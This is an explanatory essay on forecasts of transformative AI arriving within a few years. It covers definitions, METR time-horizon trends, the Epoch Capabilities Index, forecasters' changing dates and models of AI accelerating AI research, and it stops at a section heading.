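# Transformative AI within a few years: what AI companies say about short timelines and what they owe in preparation

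## What counts as transformative AI and as a short timeline

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A timeline is an estimate of when it, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. People with short timelines think transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving within about five years. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems hold this view or something near it. They say that AI able to do most of the work of their own researchers may be a few years away or less. If a company believes this about its own product, we can ask what it ought to have ready, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

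OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Their competitors include Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) calls by its other current name, SpaceXAI. Much of the evidence about these firms comes from outside organizations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. In November 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's internal data and concluded, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the computing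 power, money and test scores behind AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who at the time led the all-time rankings of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, introduced it in April 2025 along with *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might come about.

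### How large a change

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now Coefficient Giving) that was deciding which AI work to fund. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He thought this left too much to judgment, so he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

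- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a change of that size.
- It can do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly what a human would cost.
- It is itself the main driver of the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The rough definition is about AI's effects, while much of the detailed one is about its abilities. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither strictly implies the other. For example, an AI could be capable of most jobs for some time before it was doing them.

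The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is meant literally, though people tend to hear it as a figure of speech. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that readers confuse it with talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change in them after the first Industrial Revolution dwarfs the changes from the Black Death, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. By that standard, an AI industry that made office workers a good deal more productive would not count as transformative.

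### AGI, "powerful AI" and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more familiar term than transformative AI but a worse one for stating dates. It roughly means AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," as quoted in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. That definition is more demanding than the rough one because the systems must outperform people, not just match them, and the work is not limited to intellectual tasks. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) requires only that AI match or exceed humans at most economically useful *cognitive* work, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical work. Google DeepMind grades AGI in five levels by performance and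 generality, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese essay on what would count as the arrival of AGI.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. On some readings of OpenAI's definition of AGI, this is a much higher bar, so an Anthropic date for powerful AI and an OpenAI date for AGI are not directly comparable.

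Because AGI is loosely defined, people disagree about whether it has arrived. At the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and others disputed this. In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the word is still useful. In *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see it plainly and pack for it, but once they reach the first haze they can argue about whether they have entered it.

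Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. AI could be transformative without being nearly that capable. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that enormously speeds up technological development by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments, but is poor at many other tasks.

### Milestones inside an AI company

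Because the term "AGI" is so loose, the AI Futures Project has mostly replaced it with narrower milestones. The tests below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025). A forecast needs specific tests like these so that people can check it.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff | With no human coders, and 5% of the company's computing power for the AI, work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
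| Superhuman AI researcher | AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI | It passes the coder test and, on 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the top researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
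| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those same jobs with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional |

The tests for the coder and the researcher compare AI working without people to people working without AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the coding test as whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. An AI can pass this test even if the company would be better off keeping both.

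In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra names three stages of automation in a field. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could make any progress at all without humans. Farm machinery has never reached this stage, because tractors grow nothing without people to run them. AI reaches "parity" when losing it would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as is already true of chess. Her definition of "full automation" of AI research sits a little above parity. It is met if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. She thinks that for someone whose timelines are only a few years long, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median estimate of the time remaining.

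### One outlook, two dates

Suppose Ana expects transformative AI in 2029 and Ben expects it in 2038. Ana means the point at which AI takes over research at the leading AI company, while Ben means the point at which the wider economy has changed as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. They may still agree on when each will happen. Both may expect automated research in 2029, followed by several years in which firms build chip factories, power stations and robots, regulators decide what to approve, and hospitals and builders work out how to use the technology. Cotra separates AI research from AI production (the chips, factories, power plants and the rest of the physical chain behind AI) largely for this reason, and expects research to be automated first.

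The same question also reveals real disagreements. If Ben had said that automated research would arrive in 2029 and the economic transformation in 2080, he and Ana would disagree about how quickly AI's abilities lead to economic effects. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* supports Ben's side of such an argument. It argues that AI needs many complementary inventions before it raises productivity across industries, and that these inventions spread only as fast as human institutions adopt them, so a company's announcement of AGI would change nothing by itself.

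It is hard to settle this from test scores, as GDPval, OpenAI's test of real job tasks, shows. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. That could mean that adoption lags ability. Epoch thinks the test doesn't capture the whole of the work, which would mean that AI could not yet match experts across the whole job.

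Forecasters can also agree about test scores and still give very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median for AGI was then around 2031, while Erdil argued that it was several decades away. A crucial reason was that they disagreed about how much a rising score meant.

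### A timeline is a distribution

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a serious timeline spreads probability over many years. Suppose a forecaster writing at the end of 2026 gives it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031. A newspaper that wants a single date will print her median, 2031, which leaves out the 20% chance of arrival within about a year. A company that believed her forecast could not treat 2031 as the deadline for getting its safeguards to work.

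She has 30 percentage points to spread over the four years from the end of 2027 to the end of 2031, which is 7.5 points a year if she spreads them evenly. Her single most likely year (the mode) is then 2027, even though she thinks it 80% likely that 2027 will pass without transformative AI. The other half of her probability lies after 2031 and includes the possibility that transformative AI never comes.

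Suppose 2027 ends without transformative AI. If she has learned nothing else, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2031 is now 30 out of the remaining 80 points, or 37.5%, and her median moves to some date after 2031. Anyone who heard only her medians would think she had pushed the date back again, when she has only ruled out the year that passed.

The title of the *AI 2027* scenario gave the forecasters' modal, or single most likely, year for AGI. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Early in 2026, the *Guardian* and other papers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the reporters had compared an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had by then moved to the end of 2030, but the comparison exaggerated the delay.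 The forecasts have since moved earlier again.

Ord breaks down an older distribution of Kokotajlo's by presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but even on his distribution, a plan that only makes sense under one president would have been a poor bet. Ord also notes that "long" timelines used to mean thirty years or more and now mean ten to twenty.

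### Why so many forecasts assume that nobody slows down

Many forecasts are conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three months earlier, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a stricter condition, that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Such conditions exclude only a decision to hold back, so the forecasts still account for ordinary obstacles. The AI Futures model, for example, allows for growth in computing power to slow as chips, investment or electricity run short.

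One decent reason for this is that trends in test scores and computing power are evidence of what engineers could build, but very weak evidence of what a government or a board of directors will choose. Another is to avoid circularity. People read these forecasts partly to decide whether AI companies should slow down. If a forecaster assumes that the companies will slow down, the resulting late date may persuade readers that they don't need to.

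The difference can be large. Someone might put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 at 60% if nobody slows down and 10% if companies or governments do, and think a slowdown 40% likely. Her overall probability is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. She can honestly quote either 60% or 40%, and a reader who misses the condition will think she has changed her mind. The condition also makes a forecast harder to prove wrong. If the companies pause for a few months in 2027 and no such system appears, people will argue over whether the pause was "substantial".

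### Arrival, and how fast things move afterwards

People who agree on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive can still disagree about what forecasters call takeoff speed, or how quickly AI will improve after that. If the arrival date is 2029, one person might expect superintelligence within months, because AI researchers would build better AI researchers (recursive self-improvement). Another might expect it to take a decade, because experiments need computing power and new chips take time to make. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff speed at least as important as the arrival date and notes that it gets far less attention.

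Takeoff speed is also less certain than the arrival date. In the group's simulations of December 2025, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence sometimes took months, and sometimes progress stalled until more computing power became available. Lifland then put a 30% chance on getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% on under three years. Kokotajlo said that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and that he did not trust it that much on timelines. The two may also be linked. In the model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, but Kokotajlo was not sure this was right, because far more computing power would already be available at a late arrival.

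How much preparation a developer can postpone depends on how fast AI improves after the first automated researchers. If superintelligence is several years behind them, the company can study those systems, find out what is wrong with them and change its methods. If the gap is a few months, most of that work has to be finished before the automated researchers arrive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, includes among the dates people might mean a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. That could come well before economists could measure a second industrial revolution. Ord chooses his threshold with such a deadline in mind. He wants to know by when the work of making AI safe has to be done, and accepts that this makes his definition vaguer.

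## The argument from trends in what AI systems can do

The simplest argument for short timelines takes a graph of what AI systems can do and continues the line. It has three premises:

1. Measured capability has grown steadily and fast.
2. That growth will continue for a few more years.
3. AI systems at the level the line reaches by then would be transformative.

The graph usually cited in the argument from capability trends is METR's, which plots the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang calling it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

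### How METR measures a time horizon

METR set out its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then ran AI models on the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at things that take a person minutes and fail at things that take a person days. So for each model METR fits a curve that falls as the tasks get longer. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is roughly

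p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If b is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The hours are human hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in twenty minutes.

Horizons have grown faster than people who follow them closely expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about twelve hours. That same month,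 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new version of its task suite. It found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Other estimates fall in between. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

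The individual estimates are much less certain than the upward trend. METR more than doubled its number of long tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and for many of those METR estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By February, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass almost everything in it. The results then depend more on the statistical method. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

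The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, dropping METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the speed-up since 2024 may come from the tasks. Above 30 minutes, the relation is close to the one METR assumed. Estimates from a different benchmark, WeirdML, show horizons almost four times as long as METR's but doubling at a similar rate, about every five months. The growth rate seems to carry over between sets of tasks better than the length of the horizons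 does.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures progress by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. The index used 37 benchmarks when Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described it in spring 2026. Epoch uses a statistical model instead of a plain average because newer systems get near-perfect scores on old tests and few systems have taken every test. The model gives each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Because many systems have taken several of the same tests, the model can place the easy tests of 2023 and the hard ones of 2026 on one scale, as exam boards do with papers from different years. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at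 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, but on software it scored 164 to Fable's 167. By November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places. Epoch puts growth at the frontier at 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

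As a rule of thumb, about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This makes it less likely that METR's growth rate is a quirk of METR's own tasks, but the confirmation is weaker than it looks because both trends come from the same models and both measures consist largely of tasks with checkable answers.

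### From sixteen hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Counting from mid-March 2026, those doublings would take until January 2027 at the fastest of the rates above and until early 2028 at the slowest. The 80% horizon was about four hours for Mythos Preview, so it would need 5.4 doublings to reach a working month.

| Time per doubling | 50% horizon reaches a working month | 80% horizon reaches a working month |
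|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Four months | Spring 2027 | About the end of 2027 |
| 196 days | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |

The extrapolation's starting point is poorly measured. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound at the edge of what the task suite can measure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from the model's other scores that the true value was around 40 hours, longer than the longest task in the suite. From 40 hours, only 2.1 doublings remain, and at four months each the trend line would have reached a working month in November 2026. An error in the other direction would matter just as much. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, more than the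 whole extrapolation has to cover.

Still, most of these errors move the date by months. There are stronger objections to the assumption that the trend will continue, or to what it measures.

### What could bend the line

Part of the recent speed came from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies have relied on it more and more since 2024. It began as a tiny share of their computing budgets, so they could increase it much faster than the budgets grew. Once it takes up a large share, it can only grow as fast as the total. That is a decent reason to expect doubling times to drift back towards the slower, long-run rate. Todd makes a similar point about Mythos, which, judging by its price, was perhaps five times larger than the model before it. A jump of that size brings forward progress that would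 otherwise have come later.

The trend also depends on whether companies can pay for more computing power. Todd estimates that the price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so a company that quadrupled its computing power every year would see its bill grow 2.8 times a year, or 22 times in three years. Revenue has kept pace so far. By his count, the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. But he also found that the price of computing power had risen 30% in four months, the first sharp increase. He takes this as a possible sign that AI labour is becoming more valuable, but it also means that each dollar buys less of the computing power that drives the trend.

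Electricity supply is harder to expand than budgets. Suppose chips did 40% more work per unit of energy each year. Quadrupling computing power each year would still take 2.9 times the electricity each year, so a company drawing one gigawatt, about what a large nuclear reactor produces, would need more than twenty gigawatts three years later. Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build. Growth at the recent pace therefore looks very hard to sustain to the end of the decade, but the extrapolation to a working month needs only about another year of it, using chips and power that companies have mostly ordered already. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found no significant bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms over the next twelve months, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was not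 confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, agrees with METR's finding. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he says the evidence rules out a computing bottleneck that is already severe, but not one that arrives later.

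The trend could also accelerate. Many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should need to learn little more to manage several months. A reader of Todd's post objected that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can deliver a multi-week feature alone is still far from being a senior one who can guide a million-line project over years. The AI Futures Project regards this dispute as one of the main weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons, because different answers give vastly different dates.

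### Half the time is not most of the time

A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. By the estimate Todd used, Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time, but it reached 80% reliability only on tasks of up to one hour. Mistakes also add up. If a project consists of ten tasks, the AI gets each right 80% of the time, and nobody catches its errors along the way, the whole project comes out right about 11% of the time.

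The success rate a user needs depends on how easily the work can be checked. For a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes a good automatic test, 50% is plenty. A company that learns only after three months that an experiment was badly designed would want far more than 80%. METR could in principle publish horizons at 99%, but that would take roughly 300 very varied tasks for each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could pass 99% at any length.

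If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, the objection implies only a delay. A fourfold gap is two doublings, or eight months at four months per doubling. The objection is much stronger if the 80% horizon grows more slowly.

### Tasks that a computer can grade

METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. So the tests sample the work that companies find easiest to train for, and the scores will overstate how well the models handle vaguer requests, such as picking a research direction.

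METR has accepted much of this criticism and changed its tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a wider set of tasks, some much longer than those in the old suite and some open-ended. In one, the models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's summary, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued.

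AI systems also improved at messy tasks. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings can't be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to stay difficult to establish. That leaves no established trend to extrapolate for the work where people doubt extrapolation most.

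Epoch AI tried something similar with real tasks from its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

Until recently there was little systematic data on how well AI does real research work. OpenAI began to publish some in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and Google DeepMind followed when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these figures discredit the graphs. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and broken tools. The horizons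 predicted from benchmark scores are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies, so the gap is widening.

METR can partly explain why its figures differ in level from the companies'. Its human times come from skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures are experts' times, this difference could account for as much as a factor of ten, which would leave a three- or fourfold gap. But the explanation helps METR less than it seems to, because the same conversion implies that a working month on METR's scale could be about two days' work for an experienced employee.

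The growth rate matters more because, as Naam himself points out, even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that from March to October, agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A very rough fit of METR's curve to these four numbers, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

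The agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at a fair share of the short ones. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach a working month in the first half of 2029, which still counts as a short timeline. At the pace of the 80% horizon, it would take until about 2041. These dates are weak evidence because the fit uses only four numbers, and its short-task end lies outside them. OpenAI also warns, in iXBT's account, that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the real improvement. Still, the calculation shows where Naam disagrees with the people he criticises. He judges whether AI can do a job by its reliability, and by that test progress inside OpenAI has been slow.

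The agents' success also varied widely with the kind of work, and a single time horizon averages over these differences. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

In August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, while Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. The two measure against different things, and Naam's comparison is more relevant to the argument, which concludes something about AI doing real work.

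### Would month-long tasks change the economy?

Even if the trend continues and AI can do month-long software tasks in 2027 or 2028, that would not mean a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had begun. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know what time horizon would let a company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long work involves other people. Partly for this reason, the group's three forecasters gave quite different median dates in August for when an automated coder would arrive: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

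The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing AI methods from building products with them, users adopting those products, and the slower changes in firms, laws and habits that let a whole economy benefit. Electricity is their main precedent for how slow the later steps can be. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Regulators and liability slow adoption further in medicine, transport and other fields where errors can kill, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should.

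The 2026 figures give this view some support. METR's study of software developers found that AI made them between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, and programmers are among the keenest users of AI. METR thought the result too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. The evidence on adoption points the other way. By Todd's count, revenue was growing eightfold a year, and revenue is a market indicator. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer such indicators to the opinions of insiders. Customers may well buy a tool long before they have reorganised their work enough to gain much from it, as the factory owners did, so fast sales growth and small productivity gains can go together for years.

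People with short timelines accept most of this, but reply that AI only has to spread through a few AI companies to automate AI research, not through hospitals, courts and building sites. Staff at these companies build AI, know how to use it and need no regulator's permission to try it at their desks. AI has already largely spread through these companies. At OpenAI, agents' daily running time per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days, and by the middle of October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. The median researcher's use would have cost about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices, 62% more than in September.

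The reply answers the point about slow diffusion, but it makes the whole argument depend on how well AI does research inside AI companies. In that kind of work, Naam found time horizons of minutes, and METR's staff found the models' evaluation designs useless. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. If the models' judgment improves as their coding has, a few companies could automate most of their research while the rest of the economy is still learning to use the previous year's models. Otherwise, the companies' agents will complete longer and longer programming tasks, but people will still decide which tasks are worth doing.

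## The argument from AI speeding up AI research

The trends in time horizons and test scores come from years in which people did nearly all of the research. If AI systems now do a growing part of it, progress could be faster than those trends suggest. This is the second main argument for short timelines, and in November 2026 several forecasters moved their forecasts to 2027 because of it. The argument holds only if AI speeds up AI research by a lot and the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve, instead of being limited by a shortage of something else.

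### The feedback loop

A researcher who wants to get more out of the same chips has an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. An AI agent that writes the code shortens this process, so the company gets to its next model sooner. That model speeds up the coding further or takes over another step, such as designing the experiment. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more agents. So the company ends each round with more research labour than it started with, without hiring anyone.

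But researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further gain takes more work. The loop speeds up only if research labour grows faster than the problems get harder.

A simple model shows where the line falls. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. Let I be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, and S the level of the software, meaning how much AI work it gets out of the chips. Then

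S = I^r

where r is the number of times the software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. The amount of AI labour is proportional to S, and that labour adds to I, so in suitable units

dI/dt = I^r

Each doubling of I then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings of I after one year | After two years |
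|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | The same | 3 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.5 | 10.8 |

When r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. At 1.2, the software would in theory become infinitely good after about 31 months, though real software would hit physical limits long before that. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. The three cases are hard to tell apart after one year but very different after two.

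Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated r for other kinds of software, and got a value below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. These estimates are rough because they require counting all the research effort that went into a field. Companies also bought more computing power as they hired more staff, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress.

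Computing power also matters because researchers need chips to test their ideas, which the simple model leaves out. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that useful research effort grows with the square root of each. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 32% longer than the last. Some published values of r already account for the need for experimental computing power and others don't, so the same value can imply opposite conclusions.

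In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to try to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. One version of their analysis suggested that it can do so quite easily. Another, which allowed for experiments getting bigger as models do, suggested that it hardly can at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR research note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. In practice companies keep buying chips. That supports the pace of progress even when r is low, but the pace then depends on how fast the chips arrive.

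### Faster coding and faster research

The model so far has AI doing all the research, which no company claims. While people still do part of it, their part limits the speed of the whole. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the job would go only twice as fast. To get a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over at least 90% of the original work.

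This is why impressive coding figures can accompany modest gains in research. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software. Tom's Hardware lists other figures from the same announcement and notes that they are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, but faster training code does not increase research output by the same factor.

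Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Still, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as code from before 2025, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. In one common kind of model, for instance, code might have a weight of one third, so eight times as much code would multiply research output by eight to the power of one third, which is two. Kwa says that others at METR disagree. His figure also concerns researchers' labour, so the pace of progress could have risen much less if a shortage of computing power delayed experiments.

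Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how much of the company's AI research and development, not just its coding, Claude does and how independently. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% had taken no time at all and Claude had given no help with the rest, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would therefore have to come mainly from Claude helping people with work that they still lead.

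### METR's assessment of Anthropic

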